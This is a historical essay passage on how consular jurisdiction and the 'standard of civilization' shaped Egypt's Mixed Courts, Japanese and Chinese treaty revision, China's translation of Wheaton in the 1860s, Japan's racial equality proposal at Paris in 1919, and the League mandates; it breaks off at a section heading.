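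Nubar Pasha, a leading Egyptian minister, proposed in 1867 to replace this system with courts that had equal numbers of Egyptian and European judges. A French government committee answered that Egypt was "a country of still incomplete civilization". After long negotiations, France gave way in 1875, but under the final plan most of the judges were foreign. The Mixed Courts opened in 1876, with three trial courts and a court of appeal in Alexandria.

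Egypt's Mixed Courts heard civil and commercial cases between Egyptians and foreigners, and between foreigners of different nationalities. A French lawyer, Paul Maunoury, drafted their codes from French models, although he said he had also consulted Egyptian scholars and given Muslim law a French form. Foreign governments nominated their judges, and the Egyptian ruler appointed them. Egyptians made up one third of the bench, according to *Jasper Yeates Brinton* (Tracy 1970), a profile of an American who served on the courts for twenty-seven years. Egypt paid all the judges but could not reduce their salaries without the foreign powers' consent (Brinton 1926, *The Mixed Courts of Egypt*).

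Egypt's Mixed Courts probably heard far more cases than their founders expected. They accepted any civil or commercial case that involved a foreigner "however remotely" (Brown 2009, *The Precarious Life and Slow Death of the Mixed Courts of Egypt*). A single foreign shareholder was enough to bring an Egyptian company before them. According to Tracy, the judges filed nearly 40,000 written opinions in one year. Consular courts kept jurisdiction over serious crimes, family matters, and suits between foreigners of the same nationality.

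A private creditor could now sue the Egyptian government before judges whom it could not dismiss. The courts could also rule against arrangements that Britain and France supported. In 1876 the two governments approved an Egyptian decree that rearranged the national debt, but individual bondholders challenged it in the Mixed Courts and won. Todd thinks these rulings helped bring on the disorderly bankruptcy that ended in British occupation in 1882. Under the occupation, the British could not freely tax or legislate for foreign residents either.

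Egypt could not easily change a system that a dozen governments had agreed to. It finally secured a convention at Montreux in May 1937, when Britain and France feared that Egyptian nationalists might turn to Italy and Germany. The convention ended the capitulations but kept the Mixed Courts until October 1949.

### How Japan closed the consuls' courts

Japan considered a version of the Egyptian solution. In 1887 its foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, negotiated a plan under which foreign judges would form the majority in cases involving foreigners for fifteen years. Japan would also submit English translations of its new codes to the powers. Anger over the *Normanton* was still fresh, and critics inside and outside the government objected that Japan would be giving up more independence than it gained. Inoue had to resign. His successor, Okuma Shigenobu, tried to limit the foreign judges to the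 highest court. In October 1889 a nationalist threw a bomb at his carriage, and Okuma lost a leg. The government dropped this plan as well.

Japan then bargained for full control of its courts. The 1894 treaty with Britain brought no foreign judges into them. In return, Japan agreed to let foreigners live and trade throughout the country instead of only in the treaty ports. Its civil code took effect in 1898, a year before the consular courts closed. The opponents of the 1887 plan probably saved Japan from something like the Egyptian courts by holding out. Japan did not regain full control of its customs duties until 1911.

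Japan was unusual in ending foreign jurisdiction by negotiation. Kayaoglu lists sixteen countries in which Britain had held extraterritorial rights. In eleven of them, the rights ended because a colonial power had occupied the country or made it a protectorate. Only Japan, Turkey, Iran, Siam and China negotiated an end to them. In 1909 Britain gave up much of its jurisdiction in Siam, and in return Siam gave up its claims to four Malay states. Britain gave up the rest in 1937, after Siam had completed its legal codes.

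### The commission that examined China

China asked for the end of consular jurisdiction at the Paris peace conference in 1919, but the conference declined to deal with the request. At Washington in December 1921, the powers agreed to send a commission to study Chinese law and courts. The commission was supposed to meet within months, but American diplomats were still making the arrangements in the second half of 1925, according to telegrams in the U.S. State Department's *Convening of the Commission on Extraterritoriality in China*.

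The commission finally met in Beijing in January 1926. Twelve of its thirteen members represented governments that held extraterritorial rights in China, and the thirteenth was Chinese. They read China's laws and visited its courts and prisons, and in September they reported that China was not ready. Rival armies controlled much of the country and interfered with judges, many courts had too little money, and in most counties the magistrate who collected the taxes also tried the cases. The commission told China to protect its judges from soldiers, pay them properly and complete its civil, commercial and criminal codes.

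These were real failings, and Chinese lawyers had complained about several of them. The report also criticized the foreign courts and suggested that foreigners could bring suits against Chinese defendants in modern Chinese courts without an assessor. Unlike the 1902 treaty with Britain, the report gave China a list of recommendations to work from. But the commission could only recommend, and even if China had followed every recommendation, it would still have needed each power's consent. The Chinese commissioner, Wang Chonghui, signed the report with the reservation that he did not approve everything in it.

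Some foreigners in China had already lost their extraterritorial privileges. *Foreign Rights and Interests in China* (Willoughby, 1927) lists Germany, Austria and Hungary among the states no longer entitled to them. China had cancelled the German and Austrian rights during the First World War, and Soviet Russia gave up its own in 1924. German firms still rebuilt their China trade in the 1920s. This is good evidence that merchants could manage without consular courts, though not conclusive, because Germans in Shanghai appeared before the Mixed Court, where foreign assessors sat until 1927.

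The Nationalist government that took power in 1928 issued most of the missing codes within about three years. It also announced that extraterritoriality would end on 1 January 1930, but the powers agreed only to negotiate. By mid-1931 Britain had accepted a draft that would have kept its courts in Shanghai for ten more years. The talks stopped when Japan invaded Manchuria that September.

Britain and the United States gave up their extraterritorial rights in China, their wartime ally, in treaties signed on 11 January 1943. Japanese troops had occupied Shanghai's International Settlement in December 1941, so the two governments could no longer hold courts there. Kayaoglu attributes the end of extraterritoriality mainly to legal reform in Japan, Turkey and China. Todd argues that diplomacy and war ended it in Turkey and China. The dates support Todd's view of China, because its new codes had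 been in force for over a decade and its courts were hardly in better order during the war. Reform may still have left the powers with fewer reasons to ask for the rights back afterwards.

### Did merchants need these courts?

Defenders of the foreign courts argued that nobody would lend money or ship goods without knowing what law applied. This argument had some merit in the early years. Chinese magistrates had no commercial code to apply, and in Egypt even British officials who wanted stronger local courts complained that hundreds of commercial suits were unsettled in Cairo. Some British officials also meant the consular courts to be temporary. When Edmund Hornby became Britain's first supreme consular judge at Constantinople in 1857, the foreign secretary instructed him to win influence "by good example", so that the Ottomans would copy what worked.

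Local people sometimes preferred the foreign courts too. Egyptians transferred debts to foreigners so that the Mixed Courts would hear the case, and Chinese investors put money into companies registered under British law. In 1903 the Chinese government wanted to execute two writers, Zhang Binglin and Zou Rong, who had called for its overthrow from inside the Shanghai settlement. The foreign authorities refused to hand them over, and Shanghai's Mixed Court sentenced Zhang to three years in prison and Zou to two. Zou died in prison, but Zhang lived to see the revolution. People who chose a foreign court distrusted the alternative, but they may still have preferred a better court of their own to foreign control.

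Another weakness of the argument from predictable law is that the consular system was not very predictable. A merchant could not know which law would govern a contract until he knew whom he would have to sue. The Suez Canal Company and the French banks that had lent to Egypt understood this and supported Nubar's reform. Most European residents, including Britons, opposed it because they expected their own consuls to protect them. Those who gained most from delay were often small traders with a weak claim and a helpful consul.

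Commercial need did not decide where the courts went either. Foreign merchants in Latin America made the same complaints about local justice, and in Uruguay they asked for consular jurisdiction, but Kayaoglu points out that Western governments never imposed the system there. He concludes that ideas about civilization have to be part of the explanation, because power and profit alone would have led to the same demands in Montevideo as in Shanghai.

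Critics also said that the system prevented the reforms the foreign powers demanded. This was clearly true in Egypt, where foreigners paid no personal taxes unless their governments agreed, and the police could not freely enter their homes. Malcolm McIlwraith, a former British judicial adviser to the Egyptian government, complained in a passage that Brinton reprints that the courts had been hampered in everything "from murder down to the infringement of the liquor regulations". In China, the treaties held customs duties to about five per cent until the late 1920s, and the commission of 1926 then faulted the country for underpaying its judges. Civil war did more damage to Chinese courts than the tariff limit, but the limit still restricted one of the main revenues that could have paid for better courts.

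Japan is the strongest case on the other side, since its government wrote its legal codes faster to end consular jurisdiction. It also had only a few thousand Western residents, while Egypt had about 150,000 foreigners by 1930. A reviewer in the *Egyptian Gazette*, whom Tracy quotes, wrote that the educated Egyptian doubted whether his countrymen got much from the Mixed Courts beyond the privilege of being "hewers of wood and drawers of water to the invader".

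## What did China gain by translating Western international law in the 1860s?

Prince Gong, the emperor's uncle, ran the Zongli Yamen, the office that had handled China's foreign affairs since 1861. In August 1864 he complained that foreign diplomats in Beijing could quote Chinese law in an argument, while his officials could not read the foreigners' rules and so could not use them to reply. An American missionary had just translated Wheaton's *Elements of International Law* into Chinese, and the prince recommended paying to print it.

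### An earlier attempt in 1839

Lin Zexu, the commissioner the emperor sent to Guangzhou to stop the opium trade, had the same idea a generation earlier. He asked Peter Parker, an American medical missionary, to translate some passages from the Swiss jurist Vattel, who held that a state could ban foreign goods and that other nations had no right to complain. Lin could hardly follow Parker's Chinese, so his interpreter Yuan Dehui made another version. In a letter to Queen Victoria, Lin argued that a foreigner trading in England had to obey English law, so an Englishman in China should obey Chinese law. Wang's *The Dissemination of International Law and the Study of the Unequal Treaties* takes the letter as a sign of Vattel's influence, although Lin could easily have thought of this argument without him. The translation work stopped after Britain attacked and the emperor dismissed Lin.

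### How Wheaton became *Wanguo gongfa*

The new translator was W. A. P. Martin, a Presbyterian who had interpreted for an earlier American minister to China. Robert Hart, a British official in China's customs service, had already translated Wheaton's rules on diplomats, hoping to persuade the court to send some abroad. When a senior official of the Yamen asked the American minister, Anson Burlingame, to recommend an authoritative book, Burlingame backed Martin's project. Four Chinese scholars worked on the text with Martin, and four secretaries at the Yamen then polished it, according to He Qinhua's study of the translation and its influence, *《万国公法》与清末国际法* (2001).

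Some Western diplomats wanted to stop the project. The French and American chargés feared that Chinese officials would use the law to make trouble for them. Prince Gong hoped for much the same thing, and told the emperor that the book did not entirely fit Chinese institutions but contained useful methods for controlling foreign consuls. The Yamen paid 500 taels of silver towards the printing and received 300 copies for officials in the treaty ports and provinces. Martin's mission school published the book that winter as *Wanguo gongfa*, roughly "the public law of all nations".

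For his readers, Martin added maps of the two hemispheres that showed China as one country among dozens. He also softened Wheaton's remark that foreign powers had forced China to change its ways. In the Chinese version, China had relaxed its old prohibitions and now treated other countries as independent equals.

### The Danish ships

The Yamen's officials had a chance to use the book before it was printed. Prussia went to war with Denmark in February 1864, and in April the warship *Gazelle* brought a new Prussian minister, Guido von Rehfues, to the coast near Tianjin. While he travelled on to Beijing, the *Gazelle* seized three Danish merchant ships.

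The officials had read Martin's draft. They protested that Prussia had seized the ships in waters under China's exclusive control and had broken its treaty with China, and they refused to deal with Rehfues until he released the ships. In the usual account, which He Qinhua follows, Prussia freed two of the ships and paid $1,500 for the third. This success encouraged the court to approve printing the translation.

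Danish records make the victory look smaller. Jespersen's archival study of the episode, *Krigen 1864 på Kinakysten*, finds that the *Gazelle* released two of the ships, the *Caroline* and the *Catharina*, immediately after their captains agreed to take Prussian flags and papers. Both ships came from Holstein, one of the two duchies the war was being fought over, and Prussia may have been happy to claim them. If so, the Chinese protest probably did little to free them. The third ship, the *Falk*, never went back to its owner. The Prussians took it to Tianjin and sold it at auction on 5 June to their own consul.

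China's legal argument was also weaker than it sounds. Prince Gong's office noted that foreigners generally regarded the sea beyond the range of shore guns as common to all nations, and it put that range at a little over ten *li*, or roughly four miles. According to Jespersen, the *Gazelle* took the *Falk* six nautical miles off the forts at Taku. This was beyond that range, so the officials had to claim the gulf as a Chinese inner sea. Wheaton did allow states to claim some bays and gulfs, but Prussia could have disputed this one.

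Prussia still paid, and China had dealt with a European government as a neutral state whose waters a belligerent had to respect. The Danes wanted China to take this role. On 17 May, five captains and shipowners in Shanghai asked the acting Danish consul to tell the Chinese government that taking captured ships into neutral ports violated "the international laws of civilized nations". They were asking a country that Europeans did not consider fully civilized to enforce those laws against Prussia. The Chinese officials also had leverage, because Rehfues could not begin work in Beijing until they received him.

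### Words for "sovereignty" and "rights"

Martin had no settled Chinese words for several of Wheaton's basic ideas. For "sovereignty" he used *zhuquan*, which joins "master" or "ruler" to "power". In the *Guanzi*, an ancient text on government, it had meant the ruler's personal authority. Martin defined it as the supreme power to govern a state, which could rest with a monarch or with the people. He Qinhua credits him with choosing it over a term such as "imperial power". An official could now argue that a foreign court in Shanghai infringed China's sovereignty, regardless of who was emperor, and the word stayed in use after the dynasty fell. In *Sovereignty in China* (2019), Maria Adele Carrai argues that Chinese officials and thinkers kept reshaping the concept for their own purposes.

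The word for "independent" caused more trouble. Martin translated it as *zizhu*, "being one's own master", and Japan's 1876 treaty with Korea called Korea a *zizhu* state. Japan took this to mean that Korea owed China nothing. Chinese officials thought Korea still had a duty to send tribute, since they had always let Korean kings run their own affairs. The two governments went to war over Korea's status in 1894. Better wording would hardly have prevented the war, but the shared vocabulary had let both sides think the treaty supported their position.

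"Rights" had no close equivalent in Chinese. In 1839 Yuan Dehui had translated it as *daoli*, roughly "moral reason". Martin used *quan*, "power", or *quanli*, "power and profit". In the preface to a later translation, he apologized that such terms looked wrong at first and said readers would come to see he had no alternative. Confucian writers had long contrasted profit with doing right, so *quanli* made a claim of right sound rather like a claim of self-interest.

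Cheng (2017), in *Translation, Concepts of 'Right,' and the Opium Wars*, argues that neither version was simply a mistake. European writers once used "right" mainly for what is just, and later used it more for what a person is entitled to have or do. On this reading, Yuan's word captured the older sense and Martin's the newer one, which British merchants invoked when they demanded a right to free trade. Cheng's history of the word is persuasive. Cheng also claims that Yuan's translation triggered the First Opium War, but the dates cast doubt on this. Parker recorded Lin's request for the Vattel passages in July 1839, after Lin had already seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium.

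Lydia Liu puts more weight on power in *The Clash of Empires* (2004). According to *A Linguistic Approach to Late Qing China's Encounter with International Law* (Li, 2023), one of her arguments is that colonial power determined which translations prevailed. Her best example is the word *yi*, which Chinese officials used for foreigners and earlier British translators had often rendered as "foreigner". By the 1830s British officials insisted that it meant "barbarian", and their 1858 treaty banned it from Chinese official documents about Britain. The same treaty made the English text authoritative. European lawyers continued to class China as barbarous in their own books. But *quanli* spread without any treaty clause requiring it. Japanese scholars took it from Martin's book, which was reprinted in Japan by 1865, and adopted it even more readily than the Chinese did.

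Martin's word for natural law probably misled readers most. He called it *xingfa*, the law of human nature, using a central term of Neo-Confucian philosophy. His word for international law, *gongfa*, also suggested public rules that applied to everybody. Li finds that these choices made the law seem moral and universal. Wheaton had drawn on natural law too, but Chinese readers would have struggled to tell that he limited international law mostly to Christian Europe.

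*International Law as World Order in Late Imperial China* (Svarverud 2007) treats international law both as one of the Western sciences that China imported and as a way of thinking about foreign affairs. Chinese scholars helped Martin translate several more textbooks, and by the end of the century they were compiling their own. Many of Martin's terms disappeared as Chinese students began to learn from Japanese books. *Guojifa* replaced his name for international law, but *zhuquan* and *quanli* are still the ordinary Chinese words for sovereignty and rights.

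### What the book could not change

In Martin's text, an independent state could normally try anyone who committed a crime in its territory, whether native or foreign. The foreign consuls' courts were therefore an exception, and Chinese officials could now say so. Zeng Jize, who became minister to Britain and France in 1878, pointed out that Western practice exempted diplomats from local law, but not ordinary foreigners. His predecessor Guo Songtao made a similar complaint about trade. China charged five per cent on foreign goods, while Western countries set their own rates, sometimes as high as a hundred per cent.

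The law offered little help in removing these exceptions, because China had agreed to them by treaty and the same book required states to keep their treaties. It listed four ways an ordinary treaty could lapse: a party ceased to exist, its constitution changed greatly, the parties went to war, or the agreed term ran out. None of these was much use to China in 1864. China had already fought two wars with Britain, and each defeat had produced a worse treaty. In 1917, China did use war as grounds for ending its treaties with Germany and Austria-Hungary.

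China did better where it had not yet signed or ratified a treaty. When Peru asked for a commercial treaty in 1874, Chinese negotiators demanded, as a condition, better treatment for Chinese labourers, whom Peruvian employers had treated brutally. They also insisted that any trading advantage be mutual. Peru accepted both demands but still obtained consular jurisdiction over its citizens in China.

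Five years later a Chinese envoy signed away a large part of the Ili valley in Central Asia to Russia. The court refused to ratify the treaty, and in 1881 Zeng negotiated a new one that recovered most of the land. He could argue that a treaty requiring ratification did not bind China until the court ratified it. China also had an army in the region and agreed to pay Russia nine million roubles, so international law alone does not explain the result.

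Officials who used the law in this way knew its limits. Zeng called it "empty principles", because strong nations broke the rules that weak ones relied on. The reformer Zheng Guanying thought it worked between countries of equal power and might fail otherwise. Xue Fucheng, another diplomat, put more blame on China. He recalled that earlier ministers had told Westerners that China did not want to enter their international law. He thought this had given the West an excuse to deny China the law's benefits. In 1901 a writer in the journal *Waijiaobao* compared the law to warships and fortresses, which are not to blame when an unskilled commander loses a battle.

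### Did China misread "civilization"?

Lai thinks Chinese officials misunderstood what kind of law they had acquired. Until 1894 most of them had to rely on Martin's translations, which fitted the Confucian belief in a just and harmonious world order. They also had their own ranking of civilized and barbarous peoples, with China at the top, and were slow to accept one that placed them lower. In a preface to *Wanguo gongfa*, for example, Zhang Sigui described foreigners as coming to China in awe of its power and grateful for its virtue, and recommended the book as an aid to managing the frontier.

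Japan's leaders learned a different lesson. In March 1873 Otto von Bismarck told the Iwakura mission over dinner that great powers followed international law when it suited them and otherwise used force. Lai argues that the Japanese then treated the law as a set of techniques and "civilization" as a language they had to master. They used both against China in the war of 1894.

The contrast is too sharp in one respect, because Zeng and Zheng had come to view power much as Bismarck did. A naive faith in law therefore cannot explain everything. Lai is more convincing on the word "civilization". Chinese officials argued that the treaties were unfair, or that the powers broke their own rules. They seldom tried to show that China had met Europe's tests, which was the argument European lawyers were prepared to accept.

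Arnulf Becker Lorca has studied lawyers who did make that argument. *Universal International Law* (2010) argues, against the usual account, that jurists from places such as Japan, the Ottoman Empire and Latin America helped spread international law across the world. They studied the law in Europe and used its doctrines to their own countries' advantage. For example, they accepted that states made the law by consent, then insisted that their own states' consent counted too. *Mestizo International Law* (2015) extends this account to the standard of civilization, which non-Western lawyers accepted and then used to demand an end to the unequal treaties. The Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo used a similar method in 1868, when he argued from the equality of sovereign states that foreigners deserved no more protection than a country's own citizens. Article 9 of the Montevideo Convention adopted that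 rule in 1933.

*Agency, Universality, and the Politics of International Legal History* (2010), Umut Özsu's reply to Becker Lorca, points out that Becker Lorca concentrates on states that the West already considered civilized enough to bargain with. An Asante lawyer with the same training would have had no government to represent after Britain annexed the kingdom. The method also required a country to accept that Europeans had the right to set a test, even while it argued that it had passed.

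China fits Becker Lorca's account better after 1912, when it had lawyers with foreign degrees. In 1926 its government announced the end of an 1865 treaty that let only Belgium propose revisions. Chinese lawyers argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally since the signing, a doctrine they had taken from European textbooks. Belgium sued at the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague, but signed a new treaty in 1928 and dropped the case. But Belgium was a small power, and Britain kept its courts in China for another fifteen years.

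Lai may also overrate what better arguments could have achieved before 1894. Japan had new legal codes to show the British, while China had a translated textbook and did not abolish death by slicing until 1905, forty-one years after the Yamen paid for *Wanguo gongfa*.

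## Did meeting the standard make Japan an equal in 1919?

By the time the Paris peace conference opened in January 1919, Japan had done far more than China to satisfy Europe's tests. It had adopted Western-style legal codes and ended the jurisdiction of foreign consular courts. It had allied with Britain in 1902, defeated Russia in 1905, and joined the First World War on the Allied side. At the conference, it was one of the five leading powers. Japan, the United States, the British Empire, France and Italy each had two seats on the commission that drafted the Covenant of the League of Nations, while nine smaller states had one each.

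*The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference* (Shimazu, 1995) argues that Japan's leaders still felt insecure. Japan was the only non-white great power, and its leaders feared that Britain and the United States would dominate the new League. The government therefore told its delegates to seek guarantees against the disadvantages Japan might suffer "out of racial prejudice", but did not specify their terms.

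### From equality of persons to equality of nations

Baron Makino Nobuaki and Viscount Chinda Sutemi were responsible for the wording. In early February they showed drafts to Colonel House, Woodrow Wilson's adviser, and Wilson agreed to propose one of them as his own amendment. But the British objected, and Wilson was busy finishing a draft covenant before he sailed home. On 13 February, the Japanese presented their own version. It would have committed League members to give one another's citizens "equal and just treatment in every respect", without distinction of race or nationality, "as soon as possible".

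Makino and Chinda attached the racial equality clause to an article on religious freedom, which Wilson favoured and they thought the commission was unlikely to reject. Lord Robert Cecil, for Britain, asked to postpone the question. Romania, Brazil and Czechoslovakia supported Japan, but the majority preferred to drop the whole article, so the Covenant lost its religious freedom clause as well.

The two men spent the next few weeks looking for milder wording. On 25 March they met the prime ministers of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire, who objected to the word "equality" because it would also cover Chinese and Indians. Robert Borden of Canada suggested "equality between nations and just treatment of nationals". In Shimazu's account, everyone accepted this except William Hughes of Australia, who stormed out. *The Peace Terms*, a newspaper report from that March,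 describes New Zealand's William Massey and Joseph Ward as "absolutely united" with him, so Hughes may have had more support than the Japanese telegrams suggest.

By 11 April, Japan was asking only for a phrase in the Covenant's preamble endorsing "the principle of equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals". The phrase did not mention race and set no rule that a government could be accused of breaking.

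### Eleven votes out of seventeen

Cecil told the commission that the phrase was either too vague to have any effect or definite enough to let outsiders interfere in a country's domestic affairs. Vagueness was a weak objection, because the preamble already promised "open, just and honourable relations". Vittorio Orlando, the Italian prime minister, answered that practical difficulties would matter if the phrase created an obligation, but it only stated a principle. He thought the commission had to adopt the principle once somebody had raised it. Léon Bourgeois of France agreed that it was impossible to vote against "an indisputable principle of justice".

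Wilson wanted to keep national differences and racial prejudice out of the founding of the League, and he hinted that Japan should drop the matter, but Makino asked for a vote. Seventeen of the nineteen members were present, and eleven voted for the amendment: two each from Japan, France and Italy, and one each from Brazil, China, Greece, Serbia and Czechoslovakia. Nobody called for votes against, so Cecil, the two Americans and the delegates of Poland, Portugal and Romania did not have to record theirs.

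Wilson, who was chairing, then ruled that the amendment had failed. He said that the commission's decisions had to be unanimous and that there was strong opposition to the amendment.

The French objected that the commission had chosen the League's seat by majority, and French newspapers complained that President Wilson had accepted a majority for Geneva only the day before, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Peace Conference* (1919). M. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*, a digest of the commission's minutes, records Geneva as the only decision made this way. (The digest also gives the vote on Japan's amendment as "seventeen to eleven", which is impossible in a body of nineteen.) So the president did not invent the unanimity rule for the occasion, and Cecil had warned Makino in February that a simple majority could not decide so important a question. But the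 president had just allowed an exception for the choice of a city and did not allow one for Japan's amendment. As Shimazu points out, the ruling also let the United States defeat the amendment without openly opposing it.

### What Japan wanted

Historians disagree about Japan's motives. Ikei Masaru traced the proposal to the treatment of Japanese emigrants, and there is good evidence for that. In 1913, when Makino was foreign minister and Chinda was ambassador in Washington, California barred aliens who could not become citizens, including the Japanese, from owning farmland. Russell Fifield thought Japan wanted to settle its position as a great power. Paul Gordon Lauren called the proposal a demand for human rights, and Hedley Bull and Adam Watson, of the English school, also took it as a claim about the equality of all men.

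Shimazu accepts the first two explanations and adds a third, that Prime Minister Hara Takashi needed something to show to Japanese people who distrusted the League. In early February about three hundred people, including representatives of three political parties, met in Tokyo to demand an end to racial discrimination. A week later Chinda told House that his amendment would probably fail but would serve as an explanation to people at home.

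She rejects the idea that Japan was asking for universal equality. The original instructions were about disadvantages to Japan. Makino sent a Liberian supporter who approached him to the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, and the Japanese government did not want to be associated with the Pan-African Congress that met in Paris that February. Her account of the government's intentions is convincing, but the February text would have helped others besides the Japanese, and the Dominion prime ministers complained that it would cover Chinese and Indians.

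At the end of March, Jan Smuts of South Africa told the delegates that Hughes might accept a clause if it named immigration and naturalization as domestic matters. They refused. Yet on 2 April a newspaper, under the heading *Wants of Japan*, quoted Makino as saying that his country did not wish "to impose our labouring classes as immigrants" on anyone. He could have meant this and still opposed the wording Smuts described. Since 1908 Japan had kept most labourers from going to the United States by withholding their passports, under an informal agreement between the two governments. Limiting its own emigration was much less humiliating for Japan than signing a text that left other countries free to turn Japanese people away because of their race.

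### Why the British and Americans refused

Hughes was defending the "White Australia" policy. Since 1901, Australian officials had been able to exclude an immigrant who failed to write down a passage dictated in a European language. Japan protested, and in 1905 Australia changed the law to say "any prescribed language". Officials could still choose a language the applicant did not know, so a Japanese judge trained in Berlin could fail as easily as a farm labourer. Hughes was also thinking about an election at home. He threatened to make an inflammatory speech to the full conference and refuse to sign the Covenant if Japan got its clause. Louis Botha of South Africa told Makino privately that he thought Hughes was mad.

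Cecil had some sympathy for Japan, and Britain was Japan's ally, but the British government regarded immigration as a matter for the Dominions. The Japanese government found this hard to understand because it thought Britain controlled the empire's foreign policy and could overrule a Dominion. After Australians had fought and died in Britain's war for four years, no British government was likely to overrule Australia on the policy Australian voters cared about most.

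Wilson's change of mind is harder to explain. Onuma Yasuaki stresses Wilson's opponents in the United States, who were already attacking the League and seized on the Japanese proposal. The timing fits, because American support weakened around the time Wilson came back from a visit home in mid-March. House also told the Japanese that feeling on the West Coast would probably force the United States to side with Britain. Shimazu thinks domestic politics mattered less than Wilson's determination to create the League, for which he needed the British. Both explanations are consistent with Wilson caring little about the principle, and both could be right, since a speech by Hughes in Paris would have reached California newspapers within a day or so.

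### The bargain over Shandong

Japan also wanted the rights Germany had held in the Chinese province of Shandong, where Japanese troops had captured the German port in 1914. Some American delegates suspected that Japan had invented the racial equality proposal as something to give up in exchange for Shandong.

Shimazu finds little support for the view that Japan proposed the racial equality clause to gain leverage over Shandong. In February 1917 Britain had secretly promised to back Japan's claim there, and France, Italy and Russia had given similar assurances. Only the United States, among the major Allies, still had to be persuaded, and no leading Japanese delegate mentioned such a plan. Japan may still have used the clause's defeat after it happened. The British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, reported that Makino visited him on 27 April and indicated, "with great delicacy but perfect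 clearness", that a second refusal would be very serious. Makino's own telegram to Tokyo described only technical points about Shandong.

The next day Makino told the full conference that he regretted the decision on racial equality, but he did not ask for another vote. On 30 April, Wilson, Lloyd George and Clemenceau awarded the German rights to Japan. The American radio station KWIT (2019) describes Wilson's support as a gesture to appease the Japanese. But Kane's *‘Evil Customs of the Past’* quotes E. T. Williams, the American delegation's chief expert on East Asia, as calling the settlement a first step towards "the conquest of Asia".

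Tokyo's instructions show that Shandong mattered more to it than racial equality. It told its delegates to refuse to sign the peace treaty if Japan's claim to Shandong was rejected. It would accept a written declaration on racial equality in the conference's records, and Hara thought the issue did not justify leaving the League. China voted for Japan's racial equality amendment, lost Shandong to Japan nineteen days later, and refused to sign the treaty.

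### Equality for the state but not for its people

Japan's membership was still real. It had a permanent seat on the League's Council, and Cecil argued on 11 April that this already made it the complete equal of the other great powers. Japan also got to govern Germany's Pacific islands north of the equator on the League's behalf. In *League of Nations* (1919), a dispatch to newspapers in Australia and New Zealand, Murdoch complained that Japan would hold these islands on the same terms as the two Dominions held the islands to the south.

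Even as a state, Japan was not quite equal. From 24 March the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and Italy made the main decisions in a Council of Four. Lloyd George explained Japan's exclusion by saying that they were discussing purely European questions. This was partly fair, since Japan had not fought on the western front, but the United States was not a European country either and it was included. Japanese officers in Paris reported home that the exclusion proved Japan was not really a great power.

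Individual Japanese gained much less. Takao Ozawa had lived in the United States for twenty years, studied at the University of California, and spoke English at home. In 1922 the Supreme Court accepted that his character and education qualified him for citizenship, but ruled that he was ineligible because he was not white. Two years later Congress stopped nearly all immigration from Japan.

Japan had opened its whole territory to Western residents to get rid of the consuls' courts, and Australia would not do the same for the Japanese. International law did not require any country to admit immigrants, and Gong's five requirements were tests for governments, but the first of them included freedom of travel and commerce for foreigners. The episode supports the racial reading of how the standard treated people, but it is weaker evidence about how it treated states, because Japan kept its courts,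 its control of its customs duties and its seat on the Council.

### Japan's own ranking of its neighbours

Japan had used the language of civilization against other Asians for decades. In 1885 Fukuzawa Yukichi published an essay urging Japan to "escape Asia". According to Shimazu, many Japanese had come to fear that Westerners would confuse them with "backward" China and Korea. She also reports the historian Banno Junji's view that Fukuzawa was mainly excusing a temporary retreat from Korea, after Chinese troops had crushed a pro-Japanese uprising there. When war with China came in 1894, Fukuzawa called it a war between civilization and barbarism. Lai finds the same contrast in how Japanese leaders used the laws of war against China. Japan's victory left it with consular courts in China, while China had none in Japan, and this was still the case in 1919.

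Shahabuddin traces Japan's habit of claiming both equality with the strongest power and superiority over weaker neighbours to long before 1919. In the seventh century a Japanese government wrote to the Chinese emperor as one "Son of Heaven" to another, which angered him, because by custom there could be only one. Japan claimed to rank above Korea because it considered itself China's equal, while Korea only paid China tribute. In 1609 a Japanese lord conquered the Ryukyu kingdom, now Okinawa, and let its kings rule only under his inspectors. Given this history, the delegates in Paris may have seen no contradiction in asking for equality while their government enforced Japan's superiority over its neighbours.

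The February draft would not have protected Koreans in their own country, because it covered foreigners from other League members and Koreans had been Japanese subjects since Japan annexed Korea in 1910. On 1 March 1919, while Makino and Chinda were revising their text, crowds in Seoul and other towns called for independence. Japanese police and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people, and Korean estimates run to several thousand. On 15 April, four days after the vote in Paris, Japanese soldiers shut more than twenty villagers in a church at Jeam-ri, south of Seoul, shot at them and set the building on fire. Korean exiles had sent Kim Kyu-sik to Paris to ask for independence, but the conference never heard him.

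## How did the League of Nations decide when a people could govern itself?

The peace conference that never heard Kim Kyu-sik also had to decide who would govern Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces, most of which Allied troops had occupied. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa wanted to annex the territories they had taken, but Wilson had promised a peace without annexations. As a compromise, the conquerors kept the territories but agreed to govern them on behalf of the League.

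### Three classes of mandate

The United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* reprints the rules the victors agreed on for peoples they considered "not yet able to stand by themselves" in modern conditions. "Advanced nations", called mandatories, would tutor these peoples and report to the League every year, whereas Lorimer's guardians had answered to nobody. The League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945) finds an early version of this trusteeship in the Berlin Act of 1885, whose signatories promised to care for the well-being of Africans, but notes that no higher authority could hear a complaint if they did not.

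Article 22 divided the territories mainly by their people's "stage of development", and officials soon called the groups A, B and C. Iraq was in group A, which consisted of former Ottoman communities that the Covenant provisionally recognized as independent nations. Britain was supposed to give Iraq only advice and assistance until it could stand alone. The Covenant also made these communities' wishes "a principal consideration" in choosing which power would oversee them. But Britain and France divided the Arab provinces between themselves in April 1920, and Britain spent much of that year crushing a revolt in Iraq.

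Tanganyika, formerly German East Africa, was a B mandate. Britain governed it directly, but had to allow religious freedom, suppress the slave trade and give other League members equal opportunities to trade. South West Africa, now Namibia, was a C mandate, so South Africa could govern it under South African law as part of its own territory.

Only the A mandates came with any mention of standing alone. The reasons given for the C class included a small population, distance from "the centres of civilization" and being next door to the mandatory. These were odd measures of development and had little bearing on whether Samoans could govern themselves. But they suited the Dominions, which could apply their own immigration laws and tariffs in a C territory. Hughes had wanted this for New Guinea, where Australia could now keep Japanese settlers out.

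### What the Mandates Commission could find out

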